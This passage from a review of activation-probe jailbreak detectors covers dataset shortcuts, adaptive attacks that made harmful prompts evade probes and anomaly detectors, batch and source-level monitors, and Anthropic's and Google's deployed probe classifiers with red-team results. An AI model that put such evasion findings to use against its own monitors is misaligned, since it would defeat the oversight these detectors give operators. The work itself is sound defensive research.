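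The results for Llama-3.1-8B allow a rough comparison with Wang and colleagues. Using the last layer's activation at the final prompt token, Fomin's probes flagged 97.7% of AdvBench and 65.0% of HarmBench but only 0.4% of Dolly when each dataset was held out. The BeaverTails probe flagged 41.7%, 29.0% and 14.0%, respectively. The model and layer are the same, so much of the difference probably comes from the training data, although the classifiers also differ.

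Part of the improvement depends on having a similar dataset in training. In a test using activations at the tag that closes the user's message, the average detection rate was 71.1% when AdvBench and HarmBench were held out separately and 44.6% when they were held out together. Exact duplicates across datasets also make up 10.5% of the collection, and because they are all harmless, they could make false positive rates on held-out datasets slightly too low.

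With thresholds set on harmless data, the held-out probe caught 55.6% of jailbreaks at a 3.0% false positive rate, compared with 28.9% for the text filter Llama Guard 3. At a 0.4% false positive rate, it caught 20.4%, compared with 48.5% for PromptGuard 2, a small text classifier from Meta.

Fomin also tested a detector based on Mahalanobis distance to the average malicious and average harmless activations. It was less accurate than the linear probe on held-out datasets (76.0% versus 81.8%), but it wrongly flagged fewer of the Enron emails (7.3% versus 17.4%). Scaling distances by how much activations vary may therefore reduce false positives on some unfamiliar harmless text.

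### Features that identify a dataset

To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a list of features, most of which are zero for any given token. It computes

z = σ(W h + b)

where h is the activation, W and b are learned, and σ sets most entries of z to zero. The one for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, with about 47 active per token. Many correspond to a pattern that a person can recognise, such as role play or non-English text.

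A classifier could identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy using these features and 89.1% using ordinary activations, compared with about 5.6% for guessing. A probe could therefore rely on which dataset a prompt came from instead of whether it is harmful, especially since 11 of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts.

Fomin then measured how much each feature's weight in the probe depends on particular datasets. If feature j has weight w(j) when the probe is trained on everything and w(j, −i) when dataset i is omitted, its retention is

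r(j) = min over i of w(j, −i) / w(j)

If a feature's weight drops from 2 to 0.06 when one dataset is omitted, its retention is at most 0.03. Fomin counts a feature as a dataset shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. On Llama-3.1-8B, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) fell below that cutoff. The share ranges from 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

Low retention doesn't always mean a feature is a false cue. Six of the shortcut features depended on Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password. A feature that detected such attempts would probably lose much of its weight if Mosscap were removed, even though it detected genuine attacks.

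Removing the 14 features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, so Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap. Other features may carry much the same information. Removing the 16 directions that best identify datasets from ordinary activations lowered accuracy by 1.75 points overall, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one set of prompt injections but fell by 34.4 points on another. The information that identifies a dataset evidently overlaps with the information needed to detect attacks, so one can't simply delete it.

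### Whether the model holds a usable signal

A probe that has learned shortcuts can fail even when the model's activations contain a signal of harm that another probe could use. Wang and colleagues found evidence of such a signal when they asked three models directly whether prompts were malicious. The models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of prompts in AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that probes fail to use this understanding.

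That test is much easier than the cleaned requests or XSTest, for which they give no comparable results. The question may also make the model compute something it wouldn't compute while just reading the request. If so, that information might not be available to an ordinary probe.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested whether a probe works better when the model is told to classify the input. They added this instruction after the user's message and read the activation where the instruction ends. The system then discards the extra computation, so the answer the user receives doesn't change. On datasets held out entirely from training, naming the classes "malicious" and "benign" raised the average AUROC by 3.8 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B.

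On the Llama and Gemma models, asking for the arbitrary labels "A" and "B" improved the ranking about as much as naming harm in the instruction, which did better only at strict thresholds. David and Fomin therefore do not claim that the probe detects true harmfulness. The instruction seems to make attacks from different datasets look more alike, which is useful whether or not the model has classified them as harmful.

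The reply inversion task remains stronger evidence that models represent harm. Latent Guard's fairly low false positive rate on XSTest questions suggests that a detector can use this representation without flagging every prompt that contains an alarming word.

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) compares probes on pairs of requests about the same subject, one harmful and one legitimate. For example, one request might ask for help adapting malware for an attack, and the other for help analysing the malware after an attack. Language models generated the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them by hand. The main test uses 70 of the 450 pairs. The table gives ranges across models, and "simple probe" means a projection onto the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests.

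| Detector | Training data | AUROC | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe, five models | 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca requests | 0.701–0.860 | 94–100% | 69–99% |
| Word and character counts | The same 200 requests | 0.535–0.567 | 73–79% | 66–80% |
| Two probes that adjust for variation, three models | About 3,000 varied requests, separate from the pairs | 0.943–0.974 | 87–97% | 13–26% |

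The simple probe separated other AdvBench requests from XSTest's harmless questions with an AUROC of at least 0.996, and flagged at most 1.2% of those questions. A probe that does well on XSTest may therefore still fail to tell harmful from legitimate requests on the same subject. Three other classifiers trained on the same 200 requests erred in the other direction, flagging at most 21% of the harmless requests in the pairs but catching only 20–67% of the harmful ones.

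Even so, the simple probe scored the harmful request higher in 83–93% of pairs. A probe that responded only to subject could not do this. The word-based classifier scored the harmful request higher in 59% of pairs, and the character-based one in 70%. The activations therefore contain information that these classifiers didn't learn from the same examples.

The probes that adjust for variation provide the strongest evidence of a usable signal, because they did well without being trained on any of the pairs. Their larger and more varied training set, the adjustment, or both may explain this. Their thresholds worked less well on the other sets of pairs, where the probes caught 56–91% of harmful requests and flagged 5–14% of harmless ones.

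When Schwarz trained classifiers on some of the 70 pairs and tested them on the rest, AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995. But a classifier trained the same way on word counts reached 0.955. Language models may favour certain words when writing legitimate requests, and a classifier can learn those words without detecting harm. The requests are also undisguised, so these results don't show how well the probes would work on jailbreaks.

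### Matched controls and simple baselines

A related experiment on prompt injection shows that well-chosen controls can expose shortcuts and help remove them. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studies agents, which are language models that use tools such as email and web browsers. The usual test compares moments just after an agent reads injected text with other moments in the same attacked conversations.

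A classifier given only seven numbers describing position and text length had an AUROC of 0.91–0.98 on this test, without using the model. Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with two harmless controls. A clean twin is the same point in a conversation without the injection, and a look-alike puts a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They also tried adding each kind of control to the training data. The table gives the median percentage flagged across six models, in applications included in the training data.

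| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57 | 96 |
| With clean twins added | 22 | 89 |
| With look-alikes added | 37 | 12 |
| With both added | 16 | 9 |

Training on clean twins barely reduced false alarms on look-alikes, so removing one shortcut can leave another in place. The full method, which also adds attacks without their usual formatting, caught a median of 95% of successful attacks in familiar applications. It was less reliable in new applications, where it caught only 58% of unformatted attacks at the default threshold, compared with 95% for the standard probe.

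A jailbreak test needs harmless requests in the same templates as the harmful ones, a control that Doda's test lacked. It should also include both kinds of request without a template. If a probe flags 95% of harmful requests in templates and 90% of harmless requests in the same templates, it is mostly detecting the template. If it flags only 5% of the harmless ones, the template cannot explain the result, although differences in subject still could. Pairs like Schwarz's would control for subject. Persuasion attacks have no fixed template, so their controls would need to be harmless requests rewritten with similar appeals to authority or evidence.

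The test should also hold out entire sources of requests and families of templates. Closely related sources should be held out together, because keeping HarmBench in the training data can make detection of AdvBench look more general than it is. Removing duplicates across sources would keep copies of test prompts out of the training data.

Classifiers that use only word counts or prompt length should be trained and tested on the same data as the probe. If they do as well as the probe, the test provides no evidence that reading activations helps. If the probe does better, it uses information that they don't, but only the matched controls can indicate whether that information is about harm.

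Evaluators must choose a probe's threshold using data outside the test set. Fomin found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across held-out datasets, so choosing it after seeing the results would hide much of the difficulty of using a probe on unfamiliar prompts. The same difficulty arises when traffic changes after deployment.

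## Attackers who adapt to the detector, and the defences proposed

Traffic can also change because attackers respond to the detector. An adaptive attack succeeds only if the prompt gets a harmful answer without being flagged, and attackers can keep altering the prompt until it does. Some proposed defences make individual prompts harder to disguise, while others look for patterns across many prompts.

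### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

A detector that catches 950 of 1,000 known attacks still misses 50. If an adaptive attacker works out what those 50 have in common and writes every new prompt the same way, recall could fall from 95% to almost nothing. Recall on a fixed list is an average over prompts whose writers were not trying to evade this particular detector.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises the common practice of testing defences on jailbreaks that worked against earlier models. Weak or fixed attacks make a robust defence look easier to build than it is, as they did for many of the image detectors that Tramèr reviewed. A thorough evaluation would also include human attackers, who regularly invent jailbreaks. Companies already employ them to test production systems.

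*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey et al., 2024) found that an attack can make a model behave harmfully while both anomaly detectors and harmfulness probes classify its activations as benign. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) notes that this attack requires access to the model's input vectors, which someone typing into a chat window doesn't have.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) later found a similar weakness in a probe under a different adaptive attack. The probe, on a middle layer, separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.933 and blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts, but it blocked none of 300 adaptively attacked ones. The highest score among the 300 was −10.5, well below the threshold of −5.2, so lowering the threshold slightly would not have blocked any of them.

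### Inside the benign region

One reason to expect an anomaly detector to be harder to evade than a linear probe is that it accepts a smaller region of activation space. A linear probe divides the space with a flat boundary and passes everything on the harmless side, however unusual. Harmless prompts occupy only a small part of that side, and an anomaly detector is meant to pass only inputs that fall within it. An input in this smaller region also tends to pass the probe, but many inputs outside it can pass the probe too.

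Suppose activations have two independent entries, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across harmless prompts. The probe flags any input whose first entry exceeds 2, and the anomaly detector flags any input whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds 3.

| Activation | Probe | Anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | Passes | Passes (distance 1.1) |
| (0, 8) | Passes | Flags (distance 8) |
| (2.5, 0) | Flags | Passes (distance 2.5) |
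| (4, 0) | Flags | Flags (distance 4) |

The activation (2.5, 0) is an exception to the argument, because the anomaly detector accepts it and the probe doesn't. Such exceptions become much larger in high dimensions. In the 4,096-dimensional Gaussian example, where harmless activations lie up to about 66 units from the mean, an otherwise typical activation could be 16 standard deviations out in the probe's direction and still be accepted by the anomaly detector. The argument holds for the region that harmless activations fill, but a detector based on total distance accepts a far larger region. Reducing the activation to a few well-chosen features would make the difference between the two regions smaller.

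Even a detector that traced the benign region exactly would work only if harmful behaviour requires distinctive activations, and whether it does is an open question. Two prompts with identical activations at every layer and token would get the same distribution of answers, so prompts that get different distributions must differ somewhere in their activations. But a detector reads only some of the activations, and it checks whether they resemble those of harmless prompts in general. Activations that lead to a harmful chemistry answer might all fall within the normal range for chemistry questions. If attacks could reproduce the whole distribution of harmless activations at the places a detector reads, the total variation bound would rule out any useful detection there.

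Bailey and colleagues' result counts against the premise for the detectors they tested, but it can't show that every possible detector would fail. The jailbreaks that Lin and colleagues mapped lay farther from the harmless centre, on average, than typical harmless requests. But those attacks weren't designed to evade a detector, so they may have been able to work without that extra distance.

Harmful requests might be easier to detect once the model starts answering, since the harmfulness signal often recovers in the answer, but attackers can adapt to this too. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested a probe that reads the first few tokens of the answer. On a Llama model, the probe caught 65% of attacks selected to lower its score, and 30% still succeeded. On a Mistral model, it caught none of the adaptive attacks. In another test on Llama, it stopped every attack but also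 every harmless answer.

### Rebuilding JBShield

JBShield computes two scores from the last token's activations, one for toxic content and one for signs of a jailbreak, each at a single layer. It flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. Derya and Sunar designed an adaptive attack against JBShield, and up to 53.4% of the prompts it produced evaded detection on Llama-3-8B. JBShield's developers had reported a 0% success rate for attacks of this kind. Changing the number of calibration examples did not fix this vulnerability.

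Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), reads more of the model but reduces what it reads to 15 numbers:

1. Compute a refusal direction at each of layers 18, 25 and 32 from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.
2. For a new prompt, measure the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction at each of the last five tokens in each of the three layers. Derya and Sunar call these 15 similarities a fingerprint.
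3. Calculate the fingerprint's Mahalanobis distance from the average harmless fingerprint, d₊, and from the average harmful one, d₋. Each distance uses the covariance of its own group.
4. Take the smaller distance, M = min(d₊, d₋), and flag the prompt if M exceeds the 95th percentile of the scores from the calibration prompts.

RTV treats both ordinary harmless and ordinary harmful prompts as normal, and flags only prompts that resemble neither group. A plain harmful request therefore gets a low score, and RTV leaves it for the model to refuse. The attack on JBShield produced prompts that resembled neither group. Their similarity to the refusal direction was close to zero at layer 18, between the harmless and harmful values, but moved towards the harmful side by layer 32. Their median score was 7.1, compared with 2.7 for both harmless and harmful prompts.

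With the threshold set for 5% false positives, RTV caught all 164 of these prompts, and at 1% it caught 133. Derya and Sunar designed RTV after studying how the same attack affected those layers, so this doesn't test RTV on an unseen attack. Nine existing attacks, with 50 prompts each, provide a better test.

| Attack | RTV | JBShield |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR (rewriting by a second model) | 0.58 | 0.77 |
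| AutoDAN (evolved fluent templates) | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| GCG (optimised suffixes) | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| IJP (jailbreaks collected from users) | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| SAA (templates with an optimised suffix) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DrAttack (request split into fragments) | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Puzzler (indirect clues) | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Zulu | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Base64 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

RTV does worst on PAIR, whose fluent rewrites produce fingerprints close to those of harmless prompts. Derya and Sunar did not test harmless questions in Zulu or Base64, so RTV's perfect scores on those two attacks are open to the same doubt as T3's results on foreign languages.

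This comparison favoured JBShield, which used 30 examples of each attack and was assumed to know which attack to expect. Its scores also may not measure the same thing as RTV's. JBShield's 77% and 97% can't be shares of 50 prompts, so they must come from a different or larger test, perhaps one that included harmless prompts.

Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design and threshold. The best attack succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and needed 13 times as many search steps on average. The 53.4% success rate against JBShield leaves out 12 requests for which the attack produced no prompt. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to 47%, compared with 7% for RTV.

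They attribute RTV's resistance to a conflict between the attacker's two aims. In their account, suppressing refusal moves the activation one way along the refusal direction, while resembling a harmless prompt requires moving it the other way. This is doubtful. Harmless prompts don't trigger refusal either, so suppressing refusal should make a prompt look more like them, as Arditi and colleagues observed with an optimised suffix on Qwen-1.8B. A more plausible explanation is that it is difficult to control 15 numbers across three layers at once.

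The published formula for the attack also appears to hinder evasion, contrary to the paper's description. If the experiments used the formula as printed, a better-designed attack might succeed far more than 7% of the time. Derya and Sunar tested only Llama-3-8B and leave attacks like the one by Bailey and colleagues to future work.

Another defence is to combine different kinds of detector. *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation* (2025) proposes SafetyNet, an ensemble that includes detectors based on PCA, Mahalanobis distance and an autoencoder (a network that learns to reconstruct normal activations). Activations altered to evade one kind of detector often became easier for another to catch. On Llama-3, for example, the PCA detector's accuracy rose from 19% to 96% under an attack that evaded the nonlinear detectors. SafetyNet averaged 89.8% accuracy against adaptive attacks, while the detectors it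 was compared with fell below 10%. An operator would also need to know its false positive rate, because false alarms accumulate if any one member can flag a prompt by itself.

### Testing a batch of prompts at once

Attackers who search for a jailbreak automatically may also reveal themselves by how many attempts they make. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies and colleagues (2026) used about 660,000 queries to develop one jailbreak, which triggered many flags. They argue that systems should monitor batches of traffic as well as single exchanges.

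One way to do this is a two-sample test, which checks whether two collections could have come from the same distribution. Let P be the distribution of harmless traffic and Q the distribution of attacks. If a share ε of the batch is attacks, the batch comes from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, and the test has to distinguish this mixture from P.

The idealised detector with an AUROC of 0.92, whose attack scores average 2 standard deviations above harmless ones, illustrates the gain. In a batch of 10,000 prompts, 100 attacks raise the average score by 0.02, about twice its standard error. Counting flags is more sensitive than averaging scores. At a 1% false positive rate, a harmless batch produces about 100 flags, with a standard deviation of 10, while the batch with attacks produces about 136. The excess is clear even though the detector misses 63 of the 100 attacks. If only 10 of the prompts were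 attacks, the count would rise by less than 4, too little to notice. An equally clear signal at that rate would take 100 times as many prompts.

The best way to summarise a batch depends on how the attacks differ from harmless traffic, which the operator doesn't know in advance. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, an ICML 2026 paper, proposes a test that adapts to the difference. The test compares the activations from incoming prompts with those from an attack-free reference set. It returns an anomaly score for the batch and features that locate the difference in activation space. On the llama3-jailbreaks dataset, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

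*Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) presents SPARKER, a general-purpose test that locates differences between a sample and a reference. It uses a small number of Gaussian functions, each of which responds only to points near its centre. During training, the functions move to where the two differ most, and together they estimate how much more likely a point is under the sample than under the reference. A few functions were enough to find rare anomalies in spaces with thousands of dimensions. The applications included scientific data and network intrusions, but not jailbreaks.

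In the ICML test, jailbreaks formed two groups: scaffolded prompts, which wrap the request in a template or scenario, and direct prompts. The two groups differed from the reference in nearly perpendicular directions, so a detector that measured only one of these directions would register almost nothing from attacks in the other group.

The same two groups appear in harmless data, so the directions probably reflect the form of a prompt at least as much as its harmfulness. If so, a batch test could raise an alarm just because more users had started writing role-play prompts. Prompts that differ in one part of activation space can still trigger refusal through the same direction, so the two groups don't contradict the narrow claim that one direction controls refusal, although the paper presents them as contradicting the idea of a single refusal direction.

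Calibration keeps a batch test's false alarm rate at the chosen level only while harmless traffic still resembles the reference set. An undetected attack in the reference set could also make later attacks of the same kind look normal.

An alarm about a batch does not show which users to block, and related prompts are harder to group when an attacker spreads them over many accounts. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses this problem for attackers who query a model to copy its abilities. These attackers reportedly use many accounts in different locations, and existing batch-level defences probably detect them only afterwards.

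### Persist-3 and unseen attack sources

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, also combine evidence from many prompts, but they ask whether a stream of attack prompts comes from a new source, meaning a new pairing of attack method and target model. An alarm would warn an operator that defences tuned to known attacks may no longer be adequate.

Their detector, Persist-3, reduces each activation to at most 32 numbers with PCA and computes its squared Mahalanobis distance S_k from each known source k. It then converts each distance to a conformal p-value, using n_k calibration prompts held out from that source:

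p_k(x) = (1 + number of calibration prompts with a distance of at least S_k(x)) / (n_k + 1)

For example, if 4 of 99 calibration prompts are at least as far from the source as the new prompt, the p-value is 5/100 = 0.05. If the new prompt comes from that source, its distance is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 distances, so the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. This holds for any distribution, provided the new and calibration prompts are drawn in the same way.

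Small p-values sometimes occur by chance, so Persist-3 combines them in three steps:

1. For each known source, average −log p_k over the last ten prompts. The average is about 1 if the prompts come from that source, and larger if they don't.
2. Take the smallest of these averages, which is the evidence against the source that fits best.
3. Raise an alarm if this minimum stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

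If the averages are 1 against source A and 5 against source B, the minimum is 1 and the stream fits source A. If they are 3 and 5, the stream fits neither source well. The threshold in the main test was 2.556, which corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.08. Each decision depends on the last 12 prompts, so an earlier source soon stops affecting the result.

Qian and colleagues tested Persist-3 on four models and 11 attack sources, treating one source at a time as unseen. They compared it with SR-DKW, which accumulates evidence over the stream's whole history. The last two rows of the table come from a separate test in which each monitor supplemented an existing detector on Llama-2-7B.

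| Measure | Persist-3 | SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|
| Streams in which it detected the unseen source | 45.8% | 64.8% |
| False alarms on streams from one known source | 0 of 1,835 | 0 of 1,835 |
| False alarms on streams that switched between known sources | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Successful attacks blocked with MTK (39.7% for MTK alone) | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Successful attacks blocked with PromptGuard 2 (30.4% alone) | 37.4% | 40.0% |

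SR-DKW detected more unseen sources, although the 95% intervals overlap (33.5–62.7% and 49.0–79.3%). Its advantage depends on setting the threshold for the right stream length. In a further test with fixed thresholds, SR-DKW's false alarm rate on known sources rose from 0% for streams of 40 prompts to 14.8% for streams of 1,000, while Persist-3's rose from 0.05% to 1.0%.

Unseen sources were easier to detect the farther they lay from the nearest known source, with a correlation of 0.98 across the 11 sources. The method partly explains this correlation, since Qian and colleagues measured that distance with the same p-values that Persist-3 averages. They also prove a limit similar to the total variation bound, which is that no detector using only those p-values can distinguish a new source from a known one if both produce the same distribution of p-values.

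Adding either monitor blocked 7.0 to 10.0 percentage points more of the attacks that had originally succeeded. After an alarm, the system sent every later prompt in the stream for stricter review, and only 5 to 8 of every 100 additional interventions stopped a successful attack. As Qian and colleagues acknowledge, extra interventions can only increase the number of blocked attacks, so the gain alone doesn't show that identifying new sources is better than other ways of choosing prompts for review. A fair test would give other methods the same number of interventions. The experiment also replayed recorded prompts, assumed that review always prevents harm, and did not let attackers react.

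Persist-3 needs runs of prompts from the same source, but a real service receives prompts from many users at once. When unseen and known attacks alternated every 12 prompts, Persist-3 raised an alarm in 45% of the unseen segments. When they alternated every three prompts, this fell to 8%, although 61% of streams still had an alarm in at least one unseen segment. Qian and colleagues did not study an attacker who watches the detector and times the switches to avoid it.

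The method assumes that something else has already separated attack prompts from ordinary traffic. Its p-values measure distance from known attacks, so a run of harmless prompts unlike those attacks could also raise an alarm. The reported false alarms are all for known attacks, and the false positive rate for harmless users is unknown.

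## Activation probes in deployed systems

Persist-3's false positive rate for harmless users is unknown, but a company can measure something close to it on its own traffic. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published tests of activation probes for their own models. These harmfulness probes are trained for chosen topics, mainly biological and chemical weapons at Anthropic and cyberattacks at Google. Nearly all the figures are self-reported, and outsiders cannot repeat most of the tests because the models and much of the data are private.

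### Reusing the model's own computation

A separate safety classifier has to process every prompt again. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen traffic for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested cheaper detectors that reuse what the protected model has already computed.

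They trained the detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. The test attacks included about 4,000 dangerous questions in various disguises, some of which did not appear in training, and 2,500 prompts with which human testers had obtained harmful answers from other Claude models. The study compared three linear probes:

- The mean probe averages the activations of all the tokens before scoring them.
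- The suffix probe adds a question asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, and reads the last token of that question.
- The EMA (exponential moving average) probe gives every token a score s(t), updates a running average a(t) = 0.5 s(t) + 0.5 a(t − 1), and keeps the highest value that the average reaches.

If four consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 1 and the rest score 0, the mean score is 0.004, but the running average peaks at 0.94. A single token with a score of 1 would raise the running average only to 0.5.

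The study also retrained a copy of the protected model's final layer as a classifier, which needs only one extra layer of computation per token. The baselines were separate classifiers of several sizes. The performance measure was the area under the recall curve for false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, with the rates on a logarithmic scale so that low ones count for more.

| Detector | Extra cost, as a share of the protected model's | Closest separate classifiers, by cost |
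|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | About 0.1% | Worse than the smallest (0.6%) |
| EMA probe | About 0.1% | Between 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | About 3% | Between 2% and 9% |
| Retrained final layer | About 4.25% | About 25% |

The compute figures for the EMA probe, the mean probe and the retrained layer are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential. Retrained layers outperform a classifier a quarter of the model's size according to the study's summary, but perform similarly to it according to the results section. Retraining up to 16 layers brought no clear improvement over retraining one.

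None of the attacks targeted these detectors. The human testers had worked against different Claude models protected by different classifiers.

### A cheap first stage

A probe can also decide which prompts a stronger classifier needs to see. The probe screens everything, and only the prompts that it flags go to the second stage. If the stages cost c₁ and c₂ per prompt and the probe passes on a share f of the traffic, the average cost is

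cost = c₁ + f × c₂

If the second stage uses as much compute as the protected model and the first stage passes on 5% of prompts, the second stage adds 5% of the protected model's compute. A probe that uses 0.1% brings the total to 5.1%, and the retrained layer brings it to 9.25%, compared with 100% for running the strong classifier on every prompt. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that either first stage could cut compute more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance. The EMA probe did best when the total had to stay below 5%, since the retrained layer uses most of that by itself.

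The first-stage probe can have a high false positive rate because the system blocks a prompt only if both stages flag it. If the probe flags 5% of harmless prompts and the second stage flags 2% of those, the overall false positive rate is 0.1%. But an attack that gets past the probe never reaches the stronger second-stage classifier. If the probe catches 95% of attacks and the second stage catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%.

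In some settings, the two stages together performed slightly better than the strong classifier alone, because the probe cleared harmless prompts that the strong classifier would have flagged. That advantage could disappear if attackers find prompts that reliably fool the probe.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

The system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses this design. In the previous generation, one classifier read only the prompt and another read only the answer. Attackers evaded both by scattering fragments of a request through harmless text or getting the model to answer in coded language. These tricks also made the model less capable. Two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

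The first improvement was a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. The second added a smaller classifier in front of it to screen all traffic, and the third replaced the smaller one with a linear probe that reads activations from every layer.

Training averages the probe's scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens. The training loss weights each position in proportion to exp(z̄), where z̄ is the average score for the window ending there. If an exchange had only two positions, with average scores of −4 and 2, the second would receive 99.75% of the weight. In a harmless exchange, training concentrates on the passage the probe scores highest, which makes sense when one flag is enough to cut off an answer. The live system uses an exponential moving average instead of the window, so it has to store only one number between tokens.

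Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first tested a probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers tried to get dangerous information. They set every detector to refuse 0.1% of a collection of real chatbot conversations. The probe nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and outperformed a classifier about a third that size, though it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe read all the layers, and more succeeded when it read fewer.

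Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone. Their rankings of the attacks were also less similar than those of the two text classifiers, which suggests that the probe catches some attacks that text classifiers miss.

The final system keeps the probe's score after passing an exchange to the second stage, and combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

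Throughout December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%. Some of the exchanges it would have refused may have been genuine attacks, and the refusal rate does not measure how many attacks went unflagged.

The reported saving agrees with the cost formula. Without a probe, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the total was 1/3 + 0.10 ≈ 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. A probe uses almost no compute, so the total falls to 0.055, about one eighth as much.

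| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts by human testers | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer read together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% Anthropic reported for its original classifiers. In their own table, however, the rate falls only from 0.073% to 0.05%, and both intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the final one. The probe's clearest benefit is therefore lower computing costs rather than fewer refusals.

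The human testers tried to find a single jailbreak that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer at least six of them, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability, after about 30 hours of work. None of their jailbreaks got the model to answer all eight at that level of detail.

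Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, a count too low to establish that the probe made the system harder to break. At the rate seen in the two-stage system without a probe, that many attempts would have produced 1.7 vulnerabilities on average. Assuming a constant rate and independent discoveries, testers would have had about a 48% chance of finding one or none. The rounds of testing also involved different Claude models and some changes to the questions and rewards.

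Testers in the reward programme also found no jailbreak that got the two-stage system, which had no probe, to answer all eight questions in nearly full detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The result for the final system therefore does not rule out a universal jailbreak.

### Evidence from several windows

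Averaging neighbouring scores doesn't stop technical vocabulary from setting off a probe, because a chemist's harmless question may contain many alarming terms close together. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, April 2026) proposed two changes to the training method.

The first change scores an exchange by the average of its eight highest window scores instead of using exponential weights, so one extreme window has less influence. The second adds a penalty when the suspicious windows in a harmless exchange have very different scores, which discourages isolated peaks. Harmful exchanges are exempt because evidence of harm can appear in several separate places.

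The first change requires less agreement among windows than it seems to, because a new 16-token window begins at every token and neighbouring windows overlap almost completely. A single token with an extreme score can therefore raise the scores of all eight top windows.

The table shows the effect on chemical weapons prompts, using the same logarithmic measure as the 2025 study, in percent.

| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
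|---|---|---|---|
| Original sliding-window method | 78.93 | 73.45 | 76.41 |
| Eight highest windows | 80.96 | 75.52 | 77.60 |
| Eight highest windows and penalty | 81.68 | 76.22 | 78.14 |

Most of the gain comes from the first change. The penalty adds 0.5 to 0.7 points, which on the Llama model is well within the variation between training runs. The abstract reports a 35.55% improvement in recall at a 1% false positive rate, but it is unclear whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points.

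The choice of activations made a bigger difference. On chemical prompts, reading feed-forward network outputs instead of the residual stream raised the measure by 6.6 to 12 points.

He and colleagues also tested harmful requests written in ciphers. The probe did little better than chance when the model could not read the cipher, with an AUROC of about 0.60. After fine-tuning taught the model to read it, the same probe reached up to 0.989 without retraining. A probe on a model's activations can therefore detect an encoded request only if the model has at least partly decoded it.

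These experiments used open models and mostly fixed attacks, not a deployed system. The probe still made more mistakes on long professional conversations full of technical terms. He and colleagues leave attacks designed to evade the probe for future work.

### Long prompts to Gemini

Long prompts cause a different problem for Google's probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on prompts that placed a short request inside large amounts of code. The harmless prompts of this kind averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

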